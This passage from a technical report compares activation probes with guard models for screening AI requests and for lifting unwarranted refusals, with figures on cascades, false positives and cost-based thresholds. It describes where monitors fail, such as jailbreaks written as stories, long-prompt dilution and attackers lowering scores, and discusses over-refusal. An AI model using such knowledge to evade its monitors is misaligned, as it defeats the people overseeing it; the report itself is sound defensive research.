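The method's failure on harmful requests with a jailbreak doesn't show in the first two rows, which alone would suggest that it had almost solved the problem. Goyal and Daumé traced this failure to the activations. In Qwen2.5 7B, the activations for these requests lay much closer to those for harmless requests than the activations for plain harmful requests did, so a push toward answering harmless requests also moves the model toward answering the disguised harmful ones.

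These methods steered every request, whereas a monitor that acted only on low harm scores would leave plainly harmful requests alone. It wouldn't protect against disguised harmful requests, because those score low. RISA's monitor selected only 1.1% of refused harmful requests for a second attempt, but Chang and colleagues didn't test it against attackers trying to lower the score.

### Asking for a second opinion first

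One reply to the objection is to lift a refusal only when a separate check also classifies the request as harmless. This helps a great deal if the two checks' errors are unrelated. For example, if one check wrongly clears 10% of harmful requests and the other wrongly clears 20%, together they would clear only 2%. But if the second check wrongly clears every harmful request that the first does, together they would clear 10%, and the second check would add delay without catching any more harmful requests.

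Attackers have a reason to look for requests that fool both checks. The tests of Latent Guard give an idea of how much protection might remain. On persuasive requests that had already got past Qwen2, Latent Guard missed 25% and Llama Guard missed 82.2%, so between 7% and 25% of the requests fooled both guards. If the guards' mistakes were unrelated, the share would be about 21%. Adding Llama Guard would then have reduced Latent Guard's misses only slightly, because Llama Guard missed most of the attacks itself.

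The second check also leaves more unwarranted refusals in place. If each check clears 80% of wrongly refused requests and the two checks err independently, only 64% pass both. This may be acceptable, since users who are still refused are no worse off than they would be without the monitor.

A second check may work better if it examines the new answer instead of the request. An attacker can disguise a request for a weapon recipe as a story, but a useful answer still has to contain the recipe. The software can hold the answer back until a classifier has checked all of it, which delays only the few conversations where the monitor is lifting a refusal. This check can also fail, since an attacker might ask for the answer in code or in harmless-looking pieces, but it forces the attacker to disguise the answer as well as the request.

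The reply therefore works for ordinary mistakes, but for attacks it depends on evidence that a company has to collect itself. The company would need to send disguised requests through the whole system, including the retry, and compare the number of harmful answers with and without the lifting of refusals. Two high accuracies measured separately on plain requests can't replace that test. A company can also limit the damage by lifting refusals only for subjects where a wrong answer would do little harm. That choice depends on how bad each of the two errors would be.

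No AI provider appears to have published an account of a live service that uses activations to overturn refusals. *CT0* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes the nearest example, a downloadable cybersecurity model designed to detect its own refusals from its activations and try again. However, the model is meant to reduce refusals generally and has no separate policy check to tell warranted refusals from unwarranted ones.

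## Probes compared with external guard models

A company can use either a probe or a guard model to check whether a refusal was warranted. Researchers have mostly compared the two on how many harmful requests they catch, so the evidence about harmless requests is scattered through results collected for another purpose.

### Cost per token

Cunningham and colleagues derive their figure of 377,000 operations per token from the size of the activations. Their example is a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. The probe does one multiplication and one addition for each number:

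2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A language model does roughly two operations per token for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A guard model with 4 billion parameters therefore needs

2 × 4 billion = 8 billion operations per token

which is about 21,000 times as many. One of the inputs looks wrong. The example is supposed to be Gemma 3 27B, but Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, give the width of that model's activations as 5,376. With that width the probe needs about 495,000 operations and the ratio falls to about 16,000, which makes no practical difference.

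The ratio is less informative than how much each method adds to the model's own computation. By the same rule, Gemma 3 27B needs 54 billion operations per token. The guard would add about 15% to that, and the probe less than 0.001%. A company that checks all its traffic would spend a lot of money on the extra 15%.

Reviewing only refusals takes much less computation than screening every request. If the model refuses one request in a hundred, running the guard on refused requests alone adds about 0.15%. Even a guard that used ten times as much computation, because it reasoned at length before answering, would add only 1.5%. Saving computation is a strong reason to use a probe for screening every request, but when reviewing refusals the saving is small and accuracy matters more.

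### How Constitutional Classifiers++ combines the two

In January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues described Constitutional Classifiers++, a system that pairs a probe with a guard model. The system covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's previous system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. The new guard model reads the request and answer together, and the probe reads the activations of the Claude model that is writing the answer.

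At token t the probe computes a raw score z(t), the total before the sigmoid, and during training it averages the last 16 of these:

z̄(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15)] / 16

In use, the probe replaces this with a running average that favours recent tokens, because the software then has to store only one number.

The training loss gives each token a weight that grows with its score:

loss = Σ w(t) × loss(t), where w(t) = e^z̄(t) / Σ e^z̄(s)

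Here loss(t) is the ordinary probe loss at token t, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the tokens. If an exchange has only three averaged scores, −3, −3 and 2, their weights are 0.7%, 0.7% and 98.7%, so the highest score gets nearly all the weight.

| | Plain average of the losses | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| The exchange is harmless | 0.74 | 2.10 |
| The exchange is harmful | 2.07 | 0.17 |

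If the exchange is harmless, the score of 2 is a false alarm, and the weighting nearly triples the penalty for it. If the exchange is harmful, the two low scores probably come from a harmless opening, and the weighting makes them count for almost nothing. This suits a monitor that checks answers as the model writes them, because a single high score is enough to cut off the answer to a harmless question, even if every other token scores low.

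The probe screens every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, the system calls the guard model, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 with further training, and combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × guard score

If the probe gives 2 and the guard gives −4, the final score is −0.7, which the sigmoid turns into 0.33. If the probe gives 4, the final score is 0.4, or 0.60 after the sigmoid. With a cut-off of 0.5, the guard's score therefore outweighs a probe score that mildly indicates harm, but not one as far from zero as its own.

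This arrangement is a cascade, which is better for users than a probe working alone because a flag from the probe leads to another check instead of a refusal. The company can therefore set the probe's threshold low without blocking many people. But the cascade corrects only the probe's false alarms. If Claude itself refuses a harmless question, the system has no step for reviewing that refusal.

### A month of shadow deployment

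In December 2025 Anthropic ran the system on production traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, a trial in which classifiers score real requests without affecting the replies. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the guard model. The guard cleared more than 99% of those, so the whole system flagged 0.05% of all traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% figure as the share of all queries refused, but Anthropic's public summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes it as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would be the false positive rate. The paper doesn't report how many of the flagged exchanges were harmful. Since very few people ask about such weapons, the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, and it may be well below.

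The summary also reports an 87% drop from the original system's published figure of 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the previous generation flagged 0.073% of production traffic. The drop from that baseline is about a third.

| System | Added computation, previous generation = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Production traffic flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
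| Previous generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073 |
| One guard reading request and answer together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038 |
| Small guard, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe and guard together | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050 |

Both of the new designs that used more compute flagged less traffic than the one with the probe. Replacing the small guard with a probe cut compute to an eighth and raised the flag rate by about 40%. Some of the extra flags may have been correct. However, when Cunningham and colleagues set the probe and the guards to the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations, the probe alone flagged more benign scientific requests. They give no figure for this, but one would be useful because scientists are the people most likely to be flagged by mistake.

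The safety gain is also less certain than it appears in the table. Attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, and five in 569,000 on the cascade with two guards. With counts that small, chance could explain the difference, so the saving in computation is the more reliable result.

The low flag rate is probably due more to the subject matter than to the architecture. Six months later, Anthropic reported that the safeguards on Fable 5, which covered more subjects and blocked more cautiously, triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The two figures aren't directly comparable because a session contains many exchanges, but the gap between 0.05% and anything near 5% is far wider than any gap between the designs in the table.

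### Google's probes and very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They applied the probes to the request, not the answer. The main difficulty was prompt length. Training on short prompts takes little compute, but users may paste in whole codebases, and the long harmless prompts in the tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

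A probe that averages over all the tokens missed 99% of the harmful requests in long prompts. A 50-token request makes up less than 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt, so it barely changes the average. Using the highest score instead causes false alarms, because any of the harmless tokens might produce a stray high score. One probe of that type flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. Training on long prompts helped, but made training 22 times as expensive.

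The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise between averaging and taking the maximum:

1. A small neural network transforms the activations at each token, taken from one layer near the middle of the model.
2. From the result, the probe computes a value v, which measures harm, and a weight α, which measures how much the token matters.
3. For every run of ten consecutive tokens, it computes the weighted average Σαv / Σα.
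4. The highest of these averages becomes the score.

A short harmful passage can fill a run of ten tokens, so the surrounding code can't dilute it. A single stray token usually can't determine a run's score by itself. By default, the probe uses ten sets of learned weights for this.

Kramár and colleagues compared the probe with prompted Gemini models.

| Error rate (%) | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
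|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests flagged: | | | |
| ordinary short prompts | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| ordinary long prompts | 1.23 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| cybersecurity hard negatives | 6.71 | 14.09 | 6.71 |
| multi-turn hard negatives | 11.48 | 19.67 | 13.11 |
| Harmful requests missed: | | | |
| short attacks | 8.58 | 8.58 | 16.01 |
| attacks in long prompts | 3.03 | 6.06 | 13.42 |
| multi-turn attacks | 26.25 | 13.51 | 20.85 |
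| known jailbreaks | 2.41 | 8.74 | 10.64 |
| attacks rewritten by another model | 42.46 | 20.65 | 33.87 |

The hard negatives include requests to explain a past break-in or to check code for flaws, the kind of request that defenders complain models refuse. The probe flagged fewer than half as many of them as Flash did. The percentages are consistent with a test set of about 150 requests, in which case the probe would have flagged 10 and Flash 21.

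The probe did worse than Flash on ordinary prompts, which are far more common than hard negatives. If one harmless request in a hundred is a hard negative, the short-prompt figures give a false positive rate of 0.76% for the probe and 0.44% for Flash. If one in five is, the rates are 1.9% and 3.1%. The rates are equal when hard negatives make up about 5% of harmless traffic. The probe would therefore probably produce fewer false positives for a security company, and Flash would probably produce fewer for a general chatbot.

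The probe missed about twice as many harmful requests as Flash in two of the five attack sets, and fewer in two others. Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its final output. Google's results support this claim for known jailbreaks, but not for requests that another model had rewritten as stories, 42% of which the probe missed.

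Each of these results shows a single operating point. Kramár and colleagues chose the probe's threshold primarily to avoid false alarms on ordinary traffic, and a different threshold would change every number in the probe's column. The prompted models answered yes or no, so they had no threshold to adjust.

Google's cascade also escalates different cases from Anthropic's. The probe clears low-scoring requests and flags high-scoring ones by itself, and only those in between go to a Gemini model. With about 8% of requests going to Flash, the combination had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade could also achieve a lower error than Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Most of the error bars overlap, so the evidence is again stronger for the saving than for the gain in accuracy.

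Anthropic's arrangement seems better for avoiding unwarranted refusals because it gives every flagged exchange a second check. Under Google's, the probe's most confident mistakes cause refusals without one. A company could combine the two by automatically allowing exchanges with low scores and never blocking an exchange on the probe's score alone.

### Comparisons on open models

In research from outside the large companies, probes often appear to beat guard models. Oldfield and colleagues trained a linear probe on Gemma 3 27B to recognise harmful prompts from WildGuardMix, a public dataset. The probe, which had only 5,377 parameters, scored an F1 of 86.9, compared with 76.9 for Llama Guard 3 8B and 86.6 for GPT-4o mini.

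The comparison favoured the probe, which had trained on other prompts from the same collection, while the guards and prompted models had not. Oldfield and colleagues also say they did little to optimise the prompted models' instructions. On two other collections, the probe flagged 12.5% and 32.6% of the prompts labelled harmless. More complex probes trained on the same data flagged prompts including a request for a love story in which the girl dies. Oldfield and colleagues consider such flags reasonable and attribute them to a difference in labelling standards, but a user who wanted the story would call a refusal unwarranted.

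Untuned thresholds can make guard models look worse than they are. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) found that guard models at their default thresholds caught only 8% to 22% of regulatory breaches, which they had not been trained to detect. Resetting each threshold with ten labelled pairs of examples recovered most of the loss. The researchers' probe still ranked the cases better than the guards did, but it had the advantage of examples from the same source.

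The same August 2026 audit counted false alarms on harmless prompts:

| Harmless prompts flagged (%) | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | Ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for regulatory breaches | 43.7 | 32.7 | 18.2 |
| WildGuard 7B | 1.2 | 75.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 5.6 | 56.8 | 0.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 3.2 | 19.3 | 0.2 |
| General 8B model asked to judge | 17.6 | 53.3 | 2.5 |

The guards hardly ever flagged ordinary instructions, while the probe flagged nearly one in five, which would make it useless as a filter. On OR-Bench-Hard the probe did better than every guard except Llama Guard 3, which Sadhu and colleagues think rarely flags prompts in that style whatever they contain. The probe was looking for regulatory breaches, not harm, so its figures are weak evidence of how a well-trained harm probe would perform. The guards' figures are more informative. WildGuard would confirm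 three quarters of the unwarranted refusals in OR-Bench-Hard and almost none of those in XSTest, so a company that tested it only on XSTest would badly underestimate how often it confirms unwarranted refusals.

A fairer comparison gives both classifiers the same training examples and the same false alarm rate. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, made this comparison on 15 open models. They reworded existing requests so that harmful ones looked innocent and harmless ones looked alarming. They then set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged the same number of harmless prompts as the model refused, typically 4.5% of them.

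| Classifier | Harmful prompts caught (%) |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32.1 |
| Linear probe at the end of the request | 31.5 |
| Small neural-network probe at the same token | 36.0 |
| Small neural network that reads only the text | 34.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 39.5 |

The text-only network was trained on the same examples as the probes and did about as well as the better probe. Llama Guard 3 beat both, and it also beat the published version of Latent Guard in all 15 models, contrary to the earlier comparison by Zhao and colleagues. A probe that read activations just before the reply caught 44%, more than any method in the table, but its scores followed the model's decision to refuse, which makes it nearly useless for correcting refusals.

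Probes had one clear advantage, on harmless requests that sound harmful. Mishra and colleagues created such requests by changing a word or two in harmless instructions to make them sound violent or criminal. When they set the thresholds on these prompts alone, probes with 2,000 training examples per class caught 47 to 57 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the model's refusals did, while Llama Guard 3 caught only 3 points more. The probes had learned to discount alarming words, which the text-only network had not learned to do from the same examples.

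At the same threshold, however, the linear probe flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, while the models refused only 4% of them. A company that tuned a probe on questions like the one about the Python process might stop blocking those but start blocking people who write elaborate role-play. It needs to test the probe on every kind of harmless prompt its users send.

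### Training data and instructions

A detector's training examples may matter more than whether it reads activations or text. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied probes that look for prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads. Standard probes on six open models flagged 92% to 98% of harmless passages formatted like an injection. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data cut this to between 3% and 16% in applications that the training data covered.

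With a threshold set on normal traffic, the improved probes still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. The same examples also improved a filter that read only text. A company with too many false alarms should therefore collect hard negatives before switching to another type of monitor.

Prompted guard models have no training data to fix, but their performance depends heavily on their instructions. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested a language model on detecting prompt injections with four versions of the instructions. The share of injections it caught ranged from 11% to 93%, and its false positive rate from 1.4% to 18.9%. When told to act as a security analyst, the model caught 93% of injections but also flagged 91% of a set of harmless emails. When a prompted model does worse than a probe, a poor prompt may therefore be the reason. Kramár and colleagues tried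 eight other prompts and saw no significant improvement, which makes their comparison more trustworthy than most.

### Monitors that ignore the rule

Whether a refusal is unwarranted depends on the applicable policy, so a monitor that reviews refusals should take that policy into account. Sadhu and colleagues tested whether monitors do this, using cases that each paired a written rule with a description of what somebody did. They deleted the rule, shuffled it or replaced it with one from another field. Their probe's AUROC was 0.952 with the correct rule and 0.955 with no rule, because it was detecting descriptions that sound like violations.

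Many guard models never receive the rule, so they couldn't have done better. One guard in the audit accepts a written policy, and it correctly cited the position of the relevant clause more than 90% of the time. But when the researchers replaced that clause with one permitting the same conduct, the guard changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases.

They also built a test in which neither the rule nor the case alone is enough to determine the answer. For example, a set might pair two rules, "delete records within 90 days" and "keep records for at least a year", with two companies, one that kept its records for 60 days and one that kept them for 400. Each company breaks one rule and obeys the other. Every ready-made probe and guard scored close to chance, with AUROCs of about 0.50 to 0.54. The best probe retrained on the test's own data reached 0.67.

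An ordinary 8-billion-parameter model also scored at chance when it had to answer in one token. When it could reason step by step first, its AUROC rose to 0.85, and it got all four combinations right in about three quarters of a sample of 40 sets. Sadhu and colleagues note that this shows only that the test is solvable, not that solving it requires reasoning. The test also requires comparing numbers, which may be hard for a fast classifier for reasons unrelated to policy. The guard that cited the right clause but did not apply it is better evidence of the problem.

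A probe can become outdated when a company changes its rules. For example, Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 was not. A probe trained on labels from the old policy would still classify those refusals as correct until the company relabelled its examples and retrained it. Adding the new rule to a fast guard's instructions might not be enough either. A guard that reasons from the written policy is slower, but the delay is acceptable if the guard reviews only refusals.

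### Whether they make the same mistakes

Combining a probe with a guard helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ. When Cunningham and colleagues compared how the classifiers ranked a set of attack attempts, the probe and the small guard agreed less than the two guards did, although all three had learned from similar examples. At the same refusal rate, the probe and the small guard together let through fewer attacks than either alone or the two guards together. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because they chose the best mixture of scores using the same attacks they measured it on.

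Different monitors can still miss the same harmful requests. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, 15 of 21 pairs of monitors did so more often than they would have by chance, and adding monitors helped little. For the least blunt wording, the probes caught harmful requests 3.2 times as often when the model refused them as when it answered them. Only one text guard, Llama Guard 3, had a higher ratio.

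All these figures concern harmful requests. To correct unwarranted refusals, a company needs to know whether the probe, the guard and the model misjudge the same harmless requests, and there is much less evidence on that. Mishra and colleagues found that scores at the end of the request were mostly independent of whether a particular model refused, once they allowed for how many other models refused the same request. This result was weakest for harmless requests. In 6 of the 15 models, mostly those that refuse readily, the harmless requests the model refused still scored higher than the ones it answered.

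A guard model has an advantage over a probe because it never receives the main model's activations, so it can't simply reproduce that model's refusal. It can still react to the same alarming word, as WildGuard's result on OR-Bench-Hard suggests.

### Upkeep and access

A probe works with one model, so when the company replaces the model, the activations change and it must train a new probe. After smaller updates, an old probe can still rank requests well but need a new threshold. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable* found that old probes still separated harmful requests from harmless ones after the model had further training. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tested probes before and after harmless updates and found that the false positive rate at the old threshold moved while the AUROC changed little.

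A company that monitored only the AUROC would therefore miss most of the damaging updates. Resetting the threshold on a trusted set of harmless prompts brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The company has to repeat this after every update, or refusals may increase without anyone intending it.

Sadhu and colleagues can refit their probe to an updated model with ten labelled pairs, whereas a guard stays frozen, and they consider this an advantage. For requests, it is mostly an advantage over an older probe. A guard's input is the text of the request, which is the same whichever model receives it, so a company that offers several models can put one guard in front of all of them.

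The other difference is access. Only whoever runs a model can probe it, whereas anyone who has the text can run a guard.

### Which to use

A company with access to the activations should screen all traffic with a probe and use a guard model to check whatever the probe flags. There is good evidence that this saves compute, and the second check protects users from the probe's false alarms. If even a small guard takes too much compute, Oldfield and colleagues offer a cascade that uses only the activations. It starts with a linear probe and adds more complicated terms, which multiply activations together, only when the first score is doubtful. With all its terms computed, this classifier reduced false alarms on one unfamiliar collection from 12.5% to 8.0%. That rate is still far too high to block people on the score alone, so such a monitor should log cases or send them to a person.

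A guard alone makes sense for a company with little traffic, several models or a policy that changes often. The company should test candidate guards on its own hard negatives before choosing one, because the guards in Sadhu and colleagues' audit differed far more on hard negatives than on ordinary prompts.

For reviewing refusals, the order should be reversed. The model has already screened the requests by refusing some of them, so it is practical for the company to send every refused request to a guard that reasons from the written policy. A probe that reads activations at the end of the request is worth adding if it separates warranted from unwarranted refusals in the company's own data and clears some requests that the guard gets wrong. Where a mistaken answer could do serious harm, the company can require both to agree before it lifts a refusal. Nobody has tested this combination on real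 refusals, so the case for it rests on the costs and on the audit's result for step-by-step reasoning.

A business that can reach somebody else's model only through an API can still do part of this. It can detect refusals from the stop code or the reply, use its own guard to judge the request, and then retry, rephrase or send the request to another model. It can't switch off the provider's classifiers, and a retry may trigger them again. It could also run an open model on the same text and probe that model's activations. But paying for a full pass through a second model removes the probe's cost advantage, and the score reflects how the open model represents the request, not how Claude or Astra does. For most such businesses, an ordinary guard and a substitute model will be simpler. They can also report refusals that their guard classifies as mistaken to the provider, which has access to the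 activations.

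## Choosing a threshold when the two errors cost different amounts

With any monitor, a company has to decide which scores should block an answer and which should lift a refusal. The choice depends on how serious each error is and how common harmful requests are in the monitored traffic. If the scores can be read as probabilities, a short calculation using these two factors gives the threshold.

### Two meanings of "calibrate"

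Engineers use "calibrate" both for adjusting scores to match real frequencies, so that one in five requests that score 0.2 is harmful, and for choosing a threshold. Cunningham and colleagues use it in the second sense when they describe their classifiers as calibrated.

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, did the first job without touching the second. Six general-purpose open models judged about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful, and all six models were overconfident. The usual remedy, temperature scaling, divides the raw score z by a constant T:

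p = sigmoid(z / T)

Dividing a raw score of 4 by T = 4 lowers the resulting probability from 0.98 to 0.73. The best values of T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and they reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. No verdicts changed, because the models flagged anything with a probability above 0.5, and dividing raw scores by a positive number never moves a probability across 0.5. It also never changes the order of two scores.

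At any other threshold the correction matters. A company that blocks above 0.9 would block this request before the correction and answer it afterwards.

A monitor with a good average can also be much worse on one kind of item than the other. OLMo 2 7B had the smallest gap of the five models that Hu ranked, but it missed 54% of the harmful items. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless ones. Its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated on harmful items but badly miscalibrated on harmless ones.

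### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C_r the cost of an unwarranted refusal and C_u the cost of unsafe compliance. Refusing is a mistake only if the request is harmless, so on average it costs (1 − p) × C_r. Answering costs p × C_u. Refusing is therefore cheaper when

p × C_u > (1 − p) × C_r

which rearranges to

p > C_r / (C_r + C_u)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general form of this rule for any decision between two options.

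| Cost of unsafe compliance, if an unwarranted refusal costs 1 | Refuse when the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% |

If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the company should refuse a request that is 99.8% likely to be harmless. Banks do something similar with credit cards. Elkan points out that it can be rational to decline a large payment that is most likely legitimate.

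Only the ratio of the two costs affects the threshold, and the costs need not be money. Elkan's examples include wasted time and the severity of an illness. A company can therefore skip the dollar values and ask how many unwarranted refusals it would accept to prevent one harmful answer.

Each cost is the difference in value between two outcomes. C_r is what a user with a harmless request loses by getting a refusal instead of an answer. Elkan warns that it is easy to measure such losses from different baselines. If a company counts answering a harmless request as a gain of 1 and refusing it as a loss of 1, it counts the same answer twice, which doubles C_r and raises the threshold.

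Falling back to a weaker model changes C_r too. If the weaker model gives no dangerous help and its answer loses only a tenth of the value, C_r drops from 1 to 0.1 and the threshold drops from 0.10% to 0.01%. Companies that offer a fallback therefore have good reason to intervene more readily than companies that refuse outright.

A low threshold requires scores that are accurate at very low probabilities, which few tests measure. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026), which concerns models that predict the results of actions, points out that an error in a probability changes a decision only if it moves the probability across the threshold. If a company refuses requests that score above 0.1%, a probe that gives 90% when the true probability is 40% doesn't change the decision, but one that gives 0.05% when the true probability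 is 0.2% lets through a request the company should have refused. A calibration test on a few hundred balanced items can't detect errors that small.

Some monitors produce almost no intermediate scores at which to set a threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of one reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one. When false positives were limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content. A company using such a guard to review refusals can therefore do little to adjust the balance between the two errors. It could run the guard several times and count the verdicts, but Hu found that agreement between repeated answers predicted a model's mistakes less well than its token probabilities did.

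### Blocking answers

Suppose that a monitor screens a million requests, 100 of them harmful. It catches 95% of the harmful ones and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. (These numbers are invented, as are the costs below.)

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | about 1,000 |
| Answered | 5 | about 998,900 |

Only 95 of the 1,095 blocks (8.7%) are correct. The monitor wrongly blocks about one harmless request in a thousand, but there are 9,999 harmless requests for every harmful one, so wrong blocks outnumber correct ones by about ten to one.

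The monitor may still be worth having. If one case of unsafe compliance is as bad as 1,000 unwarranted refusals, answering everything, including the 100 harmful requests, is as bad as 100,000 refusals. With the monitor, the five misses are as bad as 5,000 refusals and the false alarms add 1,000, for a total of 6,000. If unsafe compliance is only 10 times as bad as an unwarranted refusal, the monitor raises the total slightly, from 1,000 to 1,050. The monitor lowers the total only when the ratio is above about 10.5.

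Hu compares monitors with the same sum, written per request:

cost = (1 − b) × false positive rate + b × λ × false negative rate

Here b is the base rate and λ is C_u divided by C_r. OLMo 2 7B, the model that missed the most harmful content, had the lowest cost when at most 5% of the content was harmful. Other models did better when misses were penalised more heavily. But the comparison did not include using no monitor. With a false positive rate of 9.8%, OLMo would block about 98,000 harmless requests in the example and still miss 54 harmful ones. The total cost would be about 152,000, roughly 1.5 times the cost of answering every request. Real traffic contains fewer difficult items than Hu's benchmarks, so OLMo would probably do better in use, but a company should still check that using its monitor has a lower total cost than using none.

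*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives an example in which the costs are easy to set. A language model drafts replies to customers, an error that reaches a customer costs $50, and a false alarm costs $0.42. If 2% of replies contain errors, having no monitor costs $1,000 per thousand queries. The best threshold on an internal feature of the model saved 99.1% of that, leaving $9, so the monitor can have missed almost no errors. Harmful requests are rarely this easy to detect. With the same costs but an error rate of 20%, a set-up that flagged more replies became the cheapest.

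### Lifting refusals

Suppose a monitor reviews 10,000 refusals, of which 4,000 are unwarranted. It lifts 80% of the unwarranted refusals and 1% of the warranted ones, and the model answers whenever the monitor lifts a refusal. Users then get 3,200 answers they should have had in the first place and 60 harmful ones.

These error rates are plausible. On undisguised requests, Chang and colleagues correctly flagged 60% of unwarranted refusals and mistakenly flagged 1.1% of warranted ones. But if a harmful answer counts as 1,000 units of harm and an unwarranted refusal as 1, the monitor prevents 3,200 units and causes 60,000, about 19 times as much. To break even, it could release only 3 of the 6,000 harmful requests, or 0.05%. At the same ratio, the blocking monitor seemed to do far more good than harm.

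Lifting refusals at these error rates does more good than harm only if a harmful answer is less than 53 times as bad as an unwarranted refusal. That may be true of insults or petty cheating. If a harmful answer is 10 times as bad, the benefit is 3,200 and the harm is 600, counting each unwarranted refusal as 1.

### Why the base rates call for different thresholds

The two examples differ mainly in how many of the requests are harmful: 0.01% of the incoming traffic and 60% of the refusals. To see what this does to the threshold, let L be how many times more often harmful requests get a certain score than harmless ones do. Then

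p / (1 − p) = L × b / (1 − b)

and the cost rule becomes

refuse when L > (C_r / C_u) × (1 − b) / b

If answering a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the monitor should block an answer when L is above 10. It should lift a refusal only when L is below 1/1,500, meaning that among refused requests, harmless ones get such a score more than 1,500 times as often as harmful ones. The score has to outweigh the model's refusal, which is itself strong evidence of harm.

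The difference is easy to miss because teams usually train and adjust probes on roughly balanced data. Chang and colleagues, for example, fitted their scores on 75 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, a 57% base rate of harm. On data with equal numbers of each, a score equals L / (1 + L). The company should then block answers when the score is above 0.91 and lift refusals when it is below 0.0007, although both thresholds correspond to the same 0.1% probability of harm.

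Elkan proved a formula for correcting a probability for a new base rate, assuming nothing else about the population changes. Refused requests violate that assumption because the harmless ones are often hard negatives, which tend to score higher than ordinary questions. A company should therefore set the lower threshold using refusals that people have reviewed, instead of correcting scores from general traffic.

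Chang and colleagues gave each model two thresholds, one between 0.39 and 0.57 for lifting refusals and one between 0.63 and 0.70 for blocking answers. But they allowed a 5% error rate for both, which ignores how much harm each error does. Lifting 5% of the warranted refusals in the example would release 300 harmful answers.

### Google's weights

Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold of their Gemini probe by minimising a weighted average of its error rates. They weighted the false positive rate on ordinary requests at 50, the false negative rate at 5 and the false positive rate on hard negatives at 2. They explain that real attacks are very rare, that the probe should almost never flag ordinary requests, and that occasionally flagging a hard negative is acceptable.

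On the face of it, a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss. But the weights multiply rates, and harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. In the formula for the cost per request, the false positive rate has a weight of (1 − b) × C_r and the false negative rate has a weight of b × C_u. Setting the ratio of the two to 50/5 gives

C_u / C_r = (1 − b) / (10 × b)

Google's weights make a miss count about 1,000 times as much as a false alarm if one request in 10,000 is harmful, but about 10 times as much if one in 100 is. Working out the relative importance that such weights give the two errors therefore requires knowing the base rate of harmful requests.

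The effect of the weight of 2 also depends on the traffic. A refused hard negative counts as much as a refused ordinary request only if one harmless request in 26 is a hard negative. At a company where one in five is a hard negative, a refused security question counts about a sixth as much as a refused ordinary request.

Kramár and colleagues set the threshold on validation data that contained ordinary requests and short attacks but no hard negatives, so the weight of 2 affected only the overall error they later reported, not the threshold. A company that copies the method and cares about unwarranted refusals should include hard negatives in its validation data.

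Kramár and colleagues had first given misses a weight of 1. They raised it because the false negative rates were extremely high. Their results for the selected type of probe show what the change did:

| Error rate (%) | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests flagged: | | |
| ordinary short prompts | 0.21 | 0.7 |
| cybersecurity hard negatives | 2.01 | 6.71 |
| multi-turn hard negatives | 1.64 | 11.48 |
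| Harmful requests missed: | | |
| short attacks | 16.71 | 8.58 |
| multi-turn attacks | 39.38 | 26.25 |
| attacks rewritten by another model | 69.61 | 42.46 |

The heavier weight on misses roughly tripled the false positive rate on security questions and halved the number of short attacks that got through. It also changed which monitor ranked best. With misses weighted 1, the probe's overall error was 0.88% and that of the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash was 1.32%. With misses weighted 5, the probe's error was 2.64% and Flash's was 2.04%. Flash's verdicts were the same in both cases, so a ranking by weighted error depends partly on the weights.

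### Fixing the false positive rate instead

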